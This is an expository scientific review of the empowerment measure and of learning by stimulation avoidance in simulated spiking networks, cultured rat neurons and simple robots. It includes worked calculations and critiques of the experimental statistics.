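In the first example of 2005, an agent lives on an endless square grid and senses its own position. At each step it can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. In n steps it can reach its own cell, the 4 cells one step away, the 8 cells two steps away, and so on up to the 4n cells that are n steps away. These add up to 2n² + 2n + 1, so

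E = log₂(2n² + 2n + 1)

The channel capacity is log₂ 5 (2.32 bits) for one step, log₂ 13 (3.70 bits) for two steps, and log₂ 61 (about 5.93 bits) for five steps. The agent has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but it can tell only 61 results apart.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. In one version the box cannot move, and in another the agent pushes it by walking into it. They calculated five-step empowerment for both versions, with and without a sensor that reports where the box is. The ranges show how empowerment varies with the agent's starting position.

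| | Agent senses the box | Agent does not sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box slightly reduces the empowerment of an agent near it. An agent next to the box can reach 58 cells instead of 61. It loses the cell the box occupies and the two farthest cells in a straight line behind the box, because walking around it takes two extra steps. The base-2 logarithm of 58 is the 5.86 bits in the table.

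A pushable box increases the empowerment of an agent that senses it, and the increase is larger the closer the agent is to the box. The agent can still reach only 61 cells, but different routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places, so from the best position it can bring about roughly 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. Without the sensor, this gain disappears. The agent can still push the box, but the box, like the neuron in the neurosurgeon example, never affects anything the agent senses.

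A sensor for the fixed box adds nothing to empowerment, because its reading never changes. An agent new to the grid might still benefit from seeing the box when planning a route. Empowerment does not include this benefit, since the calculation takes the results of each action as given. So a sensor can provide something worth learning without adding to an agent's control.

The second example is a maze of 100 cells, where walls block some of the moves. Ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, so an agent can reach about 23 cells from the worst starting point and 85 from the best. Cells with high empowerment also tend to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Klyubin and colleagues note that a predator would lower empowerment in places where it can catch the agent, but leave average distance unchanged. This is because the agent's empowerment after death is zero if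 all its actions then have the same effect.

### Evolving sensors and actuators

An agent's empowerment depends on its body as well as its location, so Klyubin and colleagues also tried using it to design bodies. In *Empowerment* they put an agent on an endless grid with a source at the centre, whose signal weakens with distance. At each step the agent could stay or move one cell, as before. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around it and reported only which one received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm added and removed detectors at random and kept the layouts that scored highest on four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each detector.

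At the source, the best sensor gave the agent 4.32 bits, or log₂ 20, the most that a sensor with 20 possible readings can carry. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps, so the sensor set the limit. The best sensor gave 3.25 bits when the agent started 20 cells east of the source, and 2.81 bits when it started 20 cells away along both axes.

The kind of sensor changed too. Near the source, the detectors formed a cluster that indicated the agent's rough position relative to the source. Farther away, they formed an arc that indicated only its direction. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, repeated the experiment at every distance from 0 to 20 cells and found that the switch from cluster to arc was abrupt, at about 12 cells. Arcs also appeared in the evolving populations at shorter distances, but clusters scored higher there.

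They also ran the reverse experiment, fixing the sensor and evolving the actions. The sensor could distinguish 16 directions to the source, and the agent could have up to ten actions, each a jump of no more than four cells along each axis. In three places near the source, the algorithm reached 4 bits, the most that 16 readings allow, with only four actions. In the three places farther out, it reached 2.81 bits, which corresponds to seven directions, because the agent could not reach the other side of the source in four jumps. With longer jumps, the agent reached 4 bits in all six places.

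In these experiments the bodies fitted their surroundings, although nobody had specified what a good sensor for each place would look like. But the algorithm selected for empowerment directly, so the results are not evidence that natural selection favours it. Klyubin and colleagues also describe a case where a trait can increase empowerment without being useful. If sensors use resources and an animal lives in complete darkness, selection for empowerment will remove its eyes. But if the animal can produce a flash that it can see, selection will preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash serves no other purpose.

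### What the 2008 paper added

*Keep Your Options Open* states the definition more carefully. It makes explicit that p(s|a) must come from intervention, by having the agent choose its actions with a source of randomness unrelated to anything else in the world.

The paper also discusses what the agent has to know about its starting point. Suppose a button toggles a lamp that is equally likely to start on or off. This is Touchette and Lloyd's two-state system again. Whether or not the agent presses the button, the lamp ends up on half the time. Both actions have the same distribution of results, so by the proof above the agent's empowerment is zero. But an agent that knows whether the lamp was on can set it as it likes, so it has one bit of empowerment.

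To cover such cases, Klyubin and colleagues defined contextual empowerment. A context K is anything that might tell the agent about its situation before it acts, such as its earlier readings. They calculate empowerment separately for each value k of the context and take the average:

E(K) = Σ p(k) E(k)

Empowerment with the context is never less than empowerment without it, since an agent can always ignore what it knows. A result of zero without the context can therefore mean either that the agent's actions have no effect on what it senses or that their effects cancel out when averaged over situations the agent cannot tell apart.

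Klyubin and colleagues tested the idea on an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. The robot lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, while a sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. Occasionally somebody put a book in front of the robot and later took it away. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a two-state memory, updated by each action and reading, that would give the highest contextual empowerment over the 1,000 recorded actions.

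When knowing about the book would have raised empowerment noticeably, the search tended to find a memory that did nearly as well. Depending on how coarsely the researchers grouped the data, empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits without a context, from 0.61 to 2.15 with knowledge of the book, and from 0.56 to 2.15 with the best memory. The effect was small, and the researchers had set up the experiment so that the book was the only outside thing that mattered. The robot could not move the book, but its control over its own distance readings was enough for the algorithm to build a detector for the book.

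Another example is a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent can push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and it senses the angle of the pole after ten pushes. If the pole starts out leaning too far, it falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops abruptly to zero. If the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is upright. Klyubin and colleagues then had a program choose, at each step, the push that led to the highest ten-step empowerment. The program kept the pole balanced without being given that goal.

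The choice of the horizon n can change which actions look good. A predator chasing its prey spends energy and time, which lowers its empowerment over a short horizon, but if the catch keeps it alive, the chase raises its empowerment over a longer one. Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of the model. They also kept the restriction that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, though they say the definition could be extended to let it react along the way.

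### A guide for behaviour and evolution

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a utility function, which scores situations by how desirable they are. Animals' drives to keep their temperature or blood sugar within limits also act as such scores, but each species needs its own set. Empowerment has the same definition for every body and environment, and it requires knowledge of only the near future. They hypothesise that such a score could help individuals survive and give evolution quicker feedback than death alone can. They summarise the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

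The qualification matters because the best state for a particular goal may leave an agent with few options. If the goal is for the cart's pole to fall to the right, keeping it upright is a failure. Klyubin and colleagues reply that upright is still the best state to wait in when the agent doesn't yet know its goal. An agent can easily let an upright pole fall to the right, but may not be able to raise a fallen one.

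The proposal had little support as a claim about biology. The evidence came from small simulations and one robot, and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv thought it unlikely that organisms calculate empowerment. They suggested in 2008 that evolution might instead produce simpler drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, that lead to the behavior empowerment would favor. Salge and colleagues wrote five years later that the work so far was not conclusive for any of the main hypotheses behind empowerment.

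None of the three papers from 2005 and 2008 claims that an agent must control an input to learn from it. Salge and colleagues write that empowerment does not consider the learning process, and that it identifies good states once the agent's local surroundings are understood. Calculating empowerment requires the table p(s|a), so either the agent or its programmer has to know what the actions do before calculating how much control they give.

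## A mechanism for learning by stopping a stimulus (2015–2017)

A network of neurons has no table of what its actions do, so it cannot calculate how much control it has. It might still use that control, because an output that stops a stimulus also changes which spikes come next. Sinapayen, Masumori, Virgo and Ikegami developed this idea in *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance as a Primary Principle of Spiking Neural Networks* (2015) and called the result learning by stimulation avoidance (LSA). In LSA, removing a stimulus acts as a reward and applying one as a punishment. Networks with STDP tend to acquire outputs that stop a stimulus and lose outputs that start one.

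After a success, other models of reward learning in spiking networks send every connection a signal modeled on the brain chemical dopamine. LSA has no such signal and relies on STDP alone.

### How a missing spike strengthens a connection

Masumori, Ikegami and Sinapayen (2019), in *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks*, write out the STDP rule that the group also used in 2017. When both neurons have fired, the weight of the connection between them changes by

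Δw = A(1 − 1/τ)^Δt if the sending neuron fired first (Δt > 0)

Δw = −A(1 − 1/τ)^(−Δt) if the sending neuron fired second (Δt < 0)

Here Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike, in milliseconds. A sets the size of the change, and τ sets how quickly it shrinks as the time between the spikes increases. With A = 0.1 and τ = 20 ms, the change shrinks by 5% for each extra millisecond.

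Suppose that a stimulus makes an input neuron fire every 10 ms, and that an output neuron fires 3 ms after one of these spikes. The connection from input to output gains 0.1 × 0.95³, or about 0.086. If the output stops the stimulus, the input neuron falls silent and the connection keeps the whole gain. If the output has no effect, the input neuron fires again 7 ms later. The order is now reversed, so the connection loses 0.1 × 0.95⁷, or about 0.070, and its net gain is only 0.016. (This counts only the nearest input spike on each side.)

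So the connection grows more than five times as fast when the output stops the stimulus. The reward is the absence of a spike that would have weakened the connection.

The small gain without control comes from the output neuron's timing. If it had fired 7 ms after one input spike and 3 ms before the next, the connection would have lost 0.016 instead. If the output's timing is unrelated to the stimulus, any timing is as likely as the one with its two intervals swapped, so gains and losses cancel on average. Masumori's doctoral thesis, *Homeostasis by Action, Prediction, Selection in Embodied Neural Networks*, uses this to explain why a connection to a neuron that fires at random barely changes.

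But an input neuron often helps to make the output neuron fire, so the output spike tends to come soon after the input spike. Under this rule, a connection can therefore grow even if the network has no control over the stimulus. However, if weakening were a quarter stronger than strengthening, the net gain of 0.016 would become a slight loss. The group later used asymmetric rules of this kind to model living cultures.

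Now suppose the output starts the stimulus. The output neuron fires after the input neuron has been silent, and the stimulus makes the input neuron fire 3 ms later. The connection weakens by 0.086 because no recent input spike strengthens it. If this keeps happening, the connection may shrink to nothing. Sinapayen and colleagues compare this to synaptic pruning, the loss of connections in the brain.

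Pruning this one connection doesn't necessarily stop the output neuron from firing. The input neuron was silent when the output neuron fired, so noise or another neuron must have made it fire. To stop an output, the stimulus has to reach the neurons that drive it, so the group's larger simulations stimulated almost the whole network as a punishment.

The mechanism also relies on a short delay between a neuron receiving input and firing. In an earlier version of the 2017 paper, Sinapayen and colleagues note that without this delay, stopping a stimulus could not strengthen the connection.

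### Three neurons

In 2017, Sinapayen and colleagues tested the idea on a network of three excitatory neurons, each connected to the other two. One received the stimulus and another produced the output. The third, the hidden neuron, provided an indirect path between them.

When the output neuron's spikes stopped the stimulus, the direct connection from input to output grew faster than the others, even if it started out weaker. A spike crosses one connection faster than two, so the direct connection made the output neuron fire before the indirect route through an intermediate neuron could. When the researchers held the direct connection at zero, both connections on the indirect route grew instead. STDP can strengthen an indirect route because each neuron on it fires just after the one before, and stopping the stimulus prevents the later spikes that would have weakened each connection.

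When the output neuron's spikes started the stimulus, the direct connection shrank but the detour did not. The researchers also found that connections leading out of a strongly stimulated neuron grew unless LSA pruned them. A neuron that fires constantly makes others fire after it, which produces the surplus described in the worked example. They worried that every weight in a larger network might rise to its maximum.

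### A hundred neurons, and the trouble with bursts

The next simulation imitated Shahaf and Marom's selective task, in which one group of neurons has to become more active without a second group doing the same. The network had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, all connected to one another with random weights. Ten neurons received a stimulus every millisecond, and the program monitored two output zones, A and B, of ten neurons each. The stimulus stopped as soon as at least four neurons in zone A and fewer than four in zone B fired in the same millisecond. It also stopped after ten seconds without success. Either way, it resumed one to two seconds later.

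Of 20 networks, 18 learned the task, meaning their reaction time fell below four seconds and stayed there. They took 187 ± 16 seconds to learn it and reached an average reaction time of 389 ± 54 milliseconds (both ± standard error). No network succeeded without stimulation. This shows that the networks needed the stimulus, but it is little evidence about whether they needed to control it, since a network without a stimulus has nothing to stop. A stimulus that came and went at random would have been a better test of control.

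The networks had not really learned to be selective, either. Activity rose equally in both zones. The zones fired at different moments, so the network often produced the desired pattern, but it also produced the opposite one. A general rise in activity can greatly improve the result on a test like this. If all the neurons in both zones fired independently, doubling their rate from 10 to 20 spikes a second would make the desired pattern about fifteen times as frequent.

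Sinapayen and colleagues blamed bursts, in which nearly the whole network fires at once. STDP strengthens a connection when one neuron fires just before another. During a burst, almost every neuron fires just before or after almost every other, so spike timing no longer distinguishes the neurons that contributed to the output. The researchers suggested that bursts might also explain why only half of Shahaf and Marom's cultures learned the selective task.

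To suppress bursts, they gave each neuron only 20 connections and added more noise. They also changed the task so that a single spike in zone A stopped the stimulus to the input neurons, and a single spike in zone B triggered 10 ms of stimulation to every excitatory neuron outside zone B. Under these conditions, zone A became more active and zone B became less active, as LSA predicts.

When the researchers left out the punishment for zone B, the two zones were equally active on average. Individual networks favoured either one, so in some of them the zone that had no effect on the stimulus became more active than the zone that stopped it. Most of the selectivity seems to have come from the punishment. The 2017 experiments provide only indirect evidence that suppressing bursts was necessary, because they do not test the punishment in a network with bursts. In a search over different networks,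 those with 20 to 30 connections per neuron learned the simple task best. This fits the idea, because networks with more connections may have too many bursts, while those with fewer may have no route from input to output.

Another way to suppress bursts is short-term plasticity, a reversible effect that weakens a neuron's spikes when they come too close together. With it, the networks learned selectively even without direct connections from the input neurons to the output zones. In 2020, Masumori and colleagues reported much the same results without short-term plasticity, though the networks took longer.

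Masumori later called the conditions of the selective task "somewhat unnatural", because the stimulus came every millisecond and the punishment went to most of the network. The thesis repeats the task with a pulse every 10 ms, delivered only to the input neurons. The pulses paused when enough of zone A and little of zone B fired, and an extra, stronger pulse followed when zone B fired more than zone A. In the control experiment, both kinds of stimulation came at random. The difference in activity between the zones grew only in the networks that could affect the stimulus. This is much better evidence for the role of control than the comparison with no stimulus. In a typical trained network, strong connections led from the input through the hidden neurons to zone A, and almost none led to zone B.

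Networks with 1,000 neurons learned more slowly than smaller ones. Those with 3,000 learned only when each neuron had 300 connections instead of 50, and their results varied more. As a network grows, each output neuron receives more noise from the other neurons. Sinapayen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a network with 60,000 neurons cannot learn even simple behaviour. Shahaf and Marom's cultures were not much smaller, with 10,000 to 50,000 neurons.

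### The robot in the arena

The 2017 paper also used a network of 100 neurons to control a simulated robot. The robot drove around a square arena 1,000 pixels wide, at a constant speed unless it hit a wall. Two sensors, pointing forward to the left and right, stimulated two groups of input neurons when a wall was less than 80 pixels away, and the stimulation was stronger the closer the wall was. Each spike in one output zone turned the robot 30 degrees left, and each spike in the other turned it 30 degrees right. Nothing in the program identified a wall as something to avoid.

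The researchers ran 20 networks in this closed loop and 20 in an open loop, where the input neurons received constant stimulation wherever the robot went. By the end of the run, the closed-loop robots were spending 43% of their time within 80 pixels of a wall, compared with 64% for the open-loop robots.

After 400 seconds, the open-loop robots had also received far more stimulation, an average of 16 millivolts per millisecond, compared with 1.54 for the closed-loop robots, which were starting to improve. If more stimulation helped a network to learn, the open-loop robots should have had the advantage. But even without learning, stimulation makes the output neurons fire more, so the robot turns more often, and a robot that keeps turning at random is less likely to stay pressed against a wall.

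Open-loop robots spent more than 80% of their time near walls when the researchers gave them the same average stimulation as closed-loop robots. The comparison without matched stimulation had therefore understated the benefit of the closed loop, because the over-stimulated open-loop robots steered restlessly, which kept them away from the walls some of the time.

Matching the average amount of stimulation still leaves a difference in timing. The closed-loop robots were stimulated in episodes near walls, and the same amount spread evenly over time might be too weak to make many neurons fire. The researchers could have ruled this out by giving each closed-loop robot a yoked partner, which would receive the same stimulation at the same times regardless of its own behavior.

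Even the closed-loop robots did not avoid walls especially well. They spent more of their time within 80 pixels of the walls than a robot equally likely to be anywhere in the arena would have (about 29%). This is presumably in part because a robot driving straight ahead always ends up at a wall and has to turn to get away.

Sinapayen and colleagues offered another explanation involving the corners, where a robot that turns away from one wall may end up facing the other. The same turn therefore sometimes stops the stimulus and sometimes starts it, so STDP strengthens the connection at some times and weakens it at others. In terms of Klyubin and colleagues' contextual empowerment, the robot may have good control if its turn can depend on which wall it is facing, but much less if it has to make the same turn for both.

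### The case against the stimulus regulation principle

Sinapayen and colleagues also used the robot to argue against the stimulus regulation principle, which Marom and Shahaf set out in *Development, learning and memory in large random networks of cortical neurons* (2002). Under that principle, removing the stimulus only preserves the network's connections, whereas under LSA it strengthens the ones that led to the successful output.

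The networks could not learn when the sensitivity of the robot's sensors was below 5 millivolts. Performance improved as sensitivity rose to 7 millivolts and then levelled off, with the robot spending about 40% of its time near walls. Sinapayen and colleagues argue that this directly contradicts the principle, because if the intensity of stimulation drives changes in the network, more sensitive sensors should always lead to better learning.

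This doesn't follow, because a network that changes faster does not necessarily end up better. We can test the claim on the imaginary network from the discussion of Shahaf and Marom's results, which flips at random between a good arrangement and a bad one. Suppose each pulse has a 1 in 10 chance of producing the successful response in the good arrangement and a 1 in 100 chance in the bad one. Flips in both directions are equally likely, so in the long run the network receives half its pulses in each arrangement. On average, a pulse then has a 5.5% chance of ending the cycle, so a cycle lasts about 18 pulses.

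A stronger stimulus would make the network flip more often, but the network would still receive half its pulses in each arrangement, so the average would stay at 18. A network that started in the bad arrangement would reach this level sooner but would not get below it. In an experiment of fixed length, performance would therefore improve with stronger stimulation and then level off, as the robot's did.

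The explanation based on corners also undermines the argument. If corners limit how well the robot can do, they would limit a blind search too, so the limit can't be evidence for one mechanism over the other.

The behaviour of an output that starts a stimulus is no better for testing LSA against the principle. Sinapayen and colleagues say that LSA explains pruning and the principle does not. That is fair for the weakening of a particular connection, but a blind search would also tend to abandon arrangements that cause stimulation, because the stimulation keeps changing them.

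Le Feber and colleagues' cultures provide somewhat better evidence against the principle. If only the amount of stimulation mattered, training should change connections no more than a comparable period of random pulses does, but it changed them much more. However, control was not the only difference between the two conditions.

LSA also has difficulty explaining Shahaf and Marom's experiment. In the worked example, stopping the stimulus helps because it prevents the connection from losing 0.070 when the input neuron fires again 7 ms later. If the stimulus came every 20 ms, the loss would be 0.042, and if it came every 100 ms, less than 0.001. Shahaf and Marom's pulses were at least a second apart. At that interval, there is practically no loss to prevent, so the connection would change by almost the same amount whether or not the pulses stopped.

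Sinapayen and colleagues acknowledge that stimulation was less frequent in the original experiment than in their simulation, and that this difference is important. Masumori later found that simulated networks fail to learn when the interval between stimuli is too long. Shahaf and Marom also required a response 40 to 60 ms after the pulse, which is outside the 20 ms window of STDP. A chain of neurons, each firing a few milliseconds after the last, could cover that delay. But something else in the culture would have to preserve a trace of the response for a second or more, until the next pulse failed to arrive.

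The simulations therefore show that STDP in a closed loop is enough for this kind of learning when stimuli come in quick succession, but the cultures in Haifa may have learned in a different way.

### A network in a dark room

Sinapayen and colleagues concede that a network with LSA, which learns whatever stops stimulation, may end up cutting off all its input. They compare this to a well-known objection to Karl Friston's free energy principle. Critics argue that if brains act and learn to reduce surprise, as the principle holds, an animal should find a dark, empty room and stay there. A network with LSA could also end up without stimulation, but it would do so without predicting anything.

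Masumori points out that avoiding stimulation doesn't always mean avoiding objects, because the resulting behaviour depends on the body. For example, if a robot's sensors stimulated its network whenever it was far from a charging station, LSA should lead it towards the station. This makes LSA more useful to an engineer, who can choose what triggers the stimulus, but the network would still be most stable when nothing stimulated it.

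Later work suggests the same conclusion. In *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance*, Masumori and Ikegami (2023) found that networks that avoid stimuli can develop informational closure. A system has informational closure when someone who knows its present state can't predict its next state any better by also observing its surroundings.

A robot can stop the pulses in different ways, with different effects on its empowerment. If it stays away from walls, it can still bring the pulses back by driving up to one, so over a long enough horizon it keeps control of them. If it disables its own sensors, LSA would still strengthen the connections that led it to do so, but every later action would produce the same reading, so its empowerment would be zero.

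## What a network does with a stimulus it cannot stop (2015–2023)

A network can escape a sensor's effects without disabling it by weakening the connections from the stimulated neurons to the rest of the network, so that the pulses still arrive but change little. Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous regulation of self and non-self by stimulation avoidance*, proposed that cultures of rat neurons do this with pulses they cannot stop. *Neural Autopoiesis*, the longer 2020 paper, gives the evidence.

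### A hundred neurons and a virtual robot

*Emergence of Sense-Making Behavior by the Stimulus Avoidance Principle* (2015) reported that a real robot controlled by cultured neurons could get better at avoiding walls without any external reward. A year later, in *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance on Embodied Cultured Neural Networks*, Masumori, Maruyama and colleagues wrote that their earlier result had not been clear enough to support a strong claim of learning. They blamed random delays in communication with the robot and the small number of cells, so they switched to a virtual robot that moved along a line between two walls.

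Their 2016 experiment followed much the same procedure as Shahaf and Marom's, with a pulse every two seconds. In ten runs on three recording chips, the number of pulses needed went down. It did not go down when the pulses stopped at random.

The 2020 paper reports a variation on this experiment. The cultures again had at most about a hundred cells, and they grew on a chip with 11,011 electrodes in a square 1.8 mm wide. The chip could record from 126 electrodes at once, so in a culture this small each electrode could ideally follow a single cell. The researchers guessed whether a cell was excitatory or inhibitory from the shape of its spikes, and used only excitatory cells as inputs and outputs.

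The experimenters picked ten input neurons at random, or two if ten did not work, and sent in 20 pulses, one a second. They then looked for ten output neurons of which fewer than five, on average, fired 20 to 40 ms after a pulse. Because the robot turned only when more than five fired in that window, the cultures could rarely turn it at first. After a turn, the pulses stopped for five minutes while the robot crossed to the other wall. Each run had ten of these cycles. They did six closed-loop runs, on three cultures, and six open-loop runs, in which the pulses stopped at random.

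Masumori counted a run as successful if the reaction time fell by at least 30% from the first three cycles to the last three. All six closed-loop runs succeeded, compared with one of the six open-loop runs. Thresholds of 20% and 40% led to the same conclusion.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because reaction time is a poor measure in the open loop. If a random number determined when the robot turned, as the description of the open loop suggests, the curve would have stayed erratic even for a culture that had learned to respond perfectly.

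The firing of the output neurons is a better measure because it doesn't depend on what the response achieves. In the closed loop, the output neurons fired more often in the 20 ms window at the end of a run than at the start, but in the open loop they did not. Over the whole period of stimulation, their firing did not change significantly in either condition, so the closed-loop cultures had probably not just become more excitable in general, as Pimashkin and colleagues' cultures may have. The researchers had picked output neurons that responded weakly in a short test, and such neurons often respond more strongly later by chance alone. But they picked them the same way for the open loop, where their firing in the window did not rise.

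### What happened when the pulses stopped at random

In the open-loop cultures, Masumori and colleagues counted the spikes that followed within 200 ms of each pulse in all neurons except the input neurons, and found fewer in the last five minutes than in the first five. They counted the input neurons' spikes over 50 ms and found about as many as before, so the pulses were still setting off spikes where they entered the network. The researchers concluded that the connections from the input neurons had weakened.

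They give a p-value of 0.012 for this fall, which can't be right for six experiments. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs of measurements by size and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. With six pairs, the most extreme result is that all six change in the same direction. By chance, all six would fall once in 64 times and all six would rise once in 64 times, so the exact two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/64, or 0.031. The approximate version that software often uses cannot go below 0.028.

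Either the test compared units smaller than an experiment, such as single neurons or short stretches of time, or the paper gives the wrong number of experiments. The first would matter more, because neurons in one dish affect one another and may all fire less if the culture is declining. A test that treats them as independent evidence will overstate its result. The p-value of 0.018 for the rise in the closed loop has the same problem.

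Six open-loop runs would still be fair evidence that firing falls if it fell in all of them. But the runs came from only a few cultures, and Masumori describes a marked fall only in "some cases".

It is also unclear whether lack of control caused the fall. The open-loop cultures were not yoked to closed-loop ones, so the two groups may have received different numbers of pulses. A closed-loop culture that learns to respond quickly gets fewer pulses in each cycle, whereas random stops do not become more frequent as a run goes on. The open-loop cultures may therefore have had more pulses to get used to.

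### Three failures with a real robot

The group also went back to a real robot, 5 cm across, in a 60 cm by 60 cm arena. Two input neurons received pulses from its left and right distance sensors, at up to ten a second when a wall was very close. Ten output neurons controlled each wheel. Without spikes the wheels turned forwards at a set speed, and each spike slowed them a little. To reverse a wheel, its ten neurons had to produce about 42 spikes within 100 ms. To turn away from a wall, the culture had to slow one wheel more than the other, which is harder than making any six of ten neurons fire.

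The researchers ran six one-hour experiments and lost one to a technical fault. In two of the other five, the reaction time fell by at least 30%. In the three that failed, the spikes evoked outside the input neurons decreased, as in the open loop, while the input neurons kept firing. The paper reports p = 0.023 for this decrease. With three pairs, however, the exact test can't give a p-value below 0.25, because three changes in the same direction happen by chance one time in four. If each experiment counts as one observation, the failures alone therefore provide hardly any statistical evidence.

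The robots that failed were in a closed loop, and the right wheel speeds would have taken them away from the wall and stopped the pulses. They therefore had control in Klyubin's sense but did not learn to use it. Masumori and colleagues nevertheless treat the failures as further cases of a network isolating an input it cannot control.

The robot could also have failed to learn because the response to the pulses faded, which is the reverse of the order the group proposes. If the response faded for some other reason, the pulses would have lost their influence on the wheels. Consistent with this, the group also found that improvement across the five runs correlated closely (r = 0.88) with the share of connections from input to output neurons that took no more than 40 ms. Masumori suggests that weak connectivity may have caused some of the failures, along with bursts, which nobody suppressed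 in these cultures.

### Isolation by a lopsided rule

Masumori and colleagues examined STDP to find out how a network could isolate an input. Strengthening and weakening mirror each other in the version described earlier, but in many living neurons they differ, with weakening typically having a lower peak and acting over a longer time. The group therefore kept the same equations but gave strengthening and weakening separate strengths A and time windows τ. In their main example, A is 1.0 for strengthening and 1.1 for weakening, and τ is 20 ms for strengthening and 24 ms for weakening.

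Suppose the stimulus makes an input neuron fire every 10 ms, and an output neuron fires midway between two of these spikes. The connection gains 0.95⁵, or 0.774, because the output neuron fired 5 ms after the first input spike. It loses 1.1 × (23/24)⁵, or 0.889, because the next input spike came 5 ms later. Each uncontrolled stimulus therefore lowers the weight by about 0.115. The weights in the group's simulation started between 0 and 5, so an average connection would disappear after about 22 such stimuli. If the output stops the stimulus, the second input spike never comes and the connection keeps the full 0.774. With a symmetric rule, the gain and loss from an uncontrolled stimulus would cancel.

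Whether the connection grows depends on when the output neuron fires. If it fires 3 ms after one input spike and 7 ms before the next, the connection gains 0.857 and loses 0.817, so it grows even without control. Gain and loss balance when the neuron fires about 3.5 ms after the input spike. As before, these figures include only the nearest input spike on each side. The asymmetric rule therefore weakens connections to neurons that fire at times more or less unrelated to the input, but not necessarily connections to neurons that the input reliably triggers right away.

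Masumori and colleagues tested the rule in simulated networks of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons. Ten input neurons received a stimulus every 10 ms. In the closed loop, stimulation stopped for one to two seconds if more than five of ten output neurons fired within 10 ms of a stimulus. In the open loop, it stopped at random. With the symmetric rule, the connections from the input neurons grew in both conditions, so there was no isolation. With the asymmetric rule, they grew in the closed loop, but almost all shrank to zero in the open loop.

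The researchers then searched for the settings that produce this difference. They kept strengthening fixed, varied the strength of weakening from 0.8 to 1.5 and its window from 20 to 30 ms, and ran 20 networks at each setting. Their score was the average weight of the connections from the input neurons in the closed loop minus that in the open loop. Multiplying the strength of weakening by its window roughly estimates the total weakening that randomly timed spikes would cause, and the table compares this with the total strengthening.

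| Strength and window of weakening | Total weakening compared with strengthening | Connections from the input neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 20 ms | Equal | Grew with and without control |
| 1.1, 24 ms | About a third more | Grew with control, shrank without (highest score) |
| 0.95, 28 ms | About a third more | Stronger with control than without |
| 1.4, 30 ms | About twice as much | Shrank to almost nothing in both |

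The third setting has the lower peak and longer tail common in living neurons, so the group thinks the mechanism could work in a brain. Isolation requires connections to weaken more than they strengthen, but if the imbalance is too large, the network also loses the connections it could have used and learns nothing.

### Pulses once a second

Sensory adaptation, a more ordinary explanation, could also account for the cultures' behavior. Nervous systems commonly respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, whether or not the subject could have stopped it. Neuroscientists have found this adaptation in many parts of the brain and in cultures. In Twente, Le Feber and colleagues had to give up on three cultures whose response to the pulses faded too quickly.

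Masumori and colleagues accept that what they saw resembles adaptation, and argue that it was the slow kind. Fast adaptation takes less than a second and may come from synaptic fatigue, in which a neuron runs short of the chemicals that carry its signal to the next neuron. Slow adaptation takes minutes and probably comes from lasting changes in connections. They favor the slow kind because the pulses were infrequent, the decline in the robot experiments continued for more than 20 minutes, and the input neurons kept firing.

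The first two points are good, and in the experiments with the virtual robot, the five-minute pauses should have given fatigued connections time to recover. The third point does not help, because a neuron that has run short of transmitter can still fire, and its spikes would then have less effect on other neurons, which is what the recordings showed. Stronger inhibition elsewhere in the network would look the same.

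Even if the connections did weaken, the asymmetric rule is a doubtful explanation. For two neurons, the group estimates that the time between stimuli must not exceed the two windows added together, or at least about 20 stimuli a second. The simulation had 100 stimuli a second, but the cultures with the virtual robot received one. At that rate the rule predicts the opposite of what happened, because every pulse that sets off a spike would strengthen the connection, with or without control. If a neuron fires 5 ms after a pulse, its connection from the input neuron gains 0.774 and loses practically nothing when the next pulse arrives almost a second later.

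Background firing only partly solves the problem. Suppose the receiving neuron also fires five times a second at times unrelated to the pulses. Some of these spikes fall just before a pulse and some just after. Because weakening outweighs strengthening, they weaken the connection by about 0.03 per pulse on average. One spike triggered by a pulse strengthens it by more than twenty times that amount. At one pulse a second, the rule would therefore remove connections that almost never had an effect and strengthen those that did, so the response to the pulses should not fade.

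The researchers acknowledge that the frequencies don't match and suggest that the condition must be different in larger networks. The simulation shows that a local rule can treat controllable and uncontrollable inputs differently when stimuli come in quick succession, but it does not yet explain what happens in the cultures.

### Learning to cancel a stimulus

Isolation removes an input regardless of any information it might carry. An input that the network cannot stop may still follow a pattern, and Masumori and colleagues asked in *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* whether STDP could learn that pattern.

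Their smallest network had three excitatory input neurons and one inhibitory neuron, which had connections to and from each of them. The first input neuron received a signal, and 10 ms later the second received the target stimulus. The pair came again after 300 ms. For comparison, the third input neuron received equally frequent stimuli at random times. The network could not affect any of these inputs. The researchers said the network had predicted the target if the inhibitory neuron kept the second input neuron from firing when the target arrived.

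STDP can produce this in two steps. The signal makes the first input neuron fire, and if the inhibitory neuron fires shortly afterwards, the connection from the first to the second strengthens. For connections leaving the inhibitory neuron, the researchers chose a rule that strengthens inhibition when this neuron fires just before the one it inhibits. The inhibitory neuron now tends to fire between the signal and the target, so its inhibition of the second input neuron strengthens too. Eventually the signal triggers inhibition in time to cancel the effect of the target.

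In 20 simulated networks, the second input neuron came to fire much less, while the firing rates of the other two hardly changed. The networks could also cancel three simultaneous targets in three different neurons, but when the targets came one after another, the networks cancelled only the first. The researchers suspected that one inhibitory neuron with a single connection to each input neuron could not represent such a long sequence. They gave each pair of neurons 15 connections with delays of 1 to 15 ms, and the networks then learned to cancel all three.

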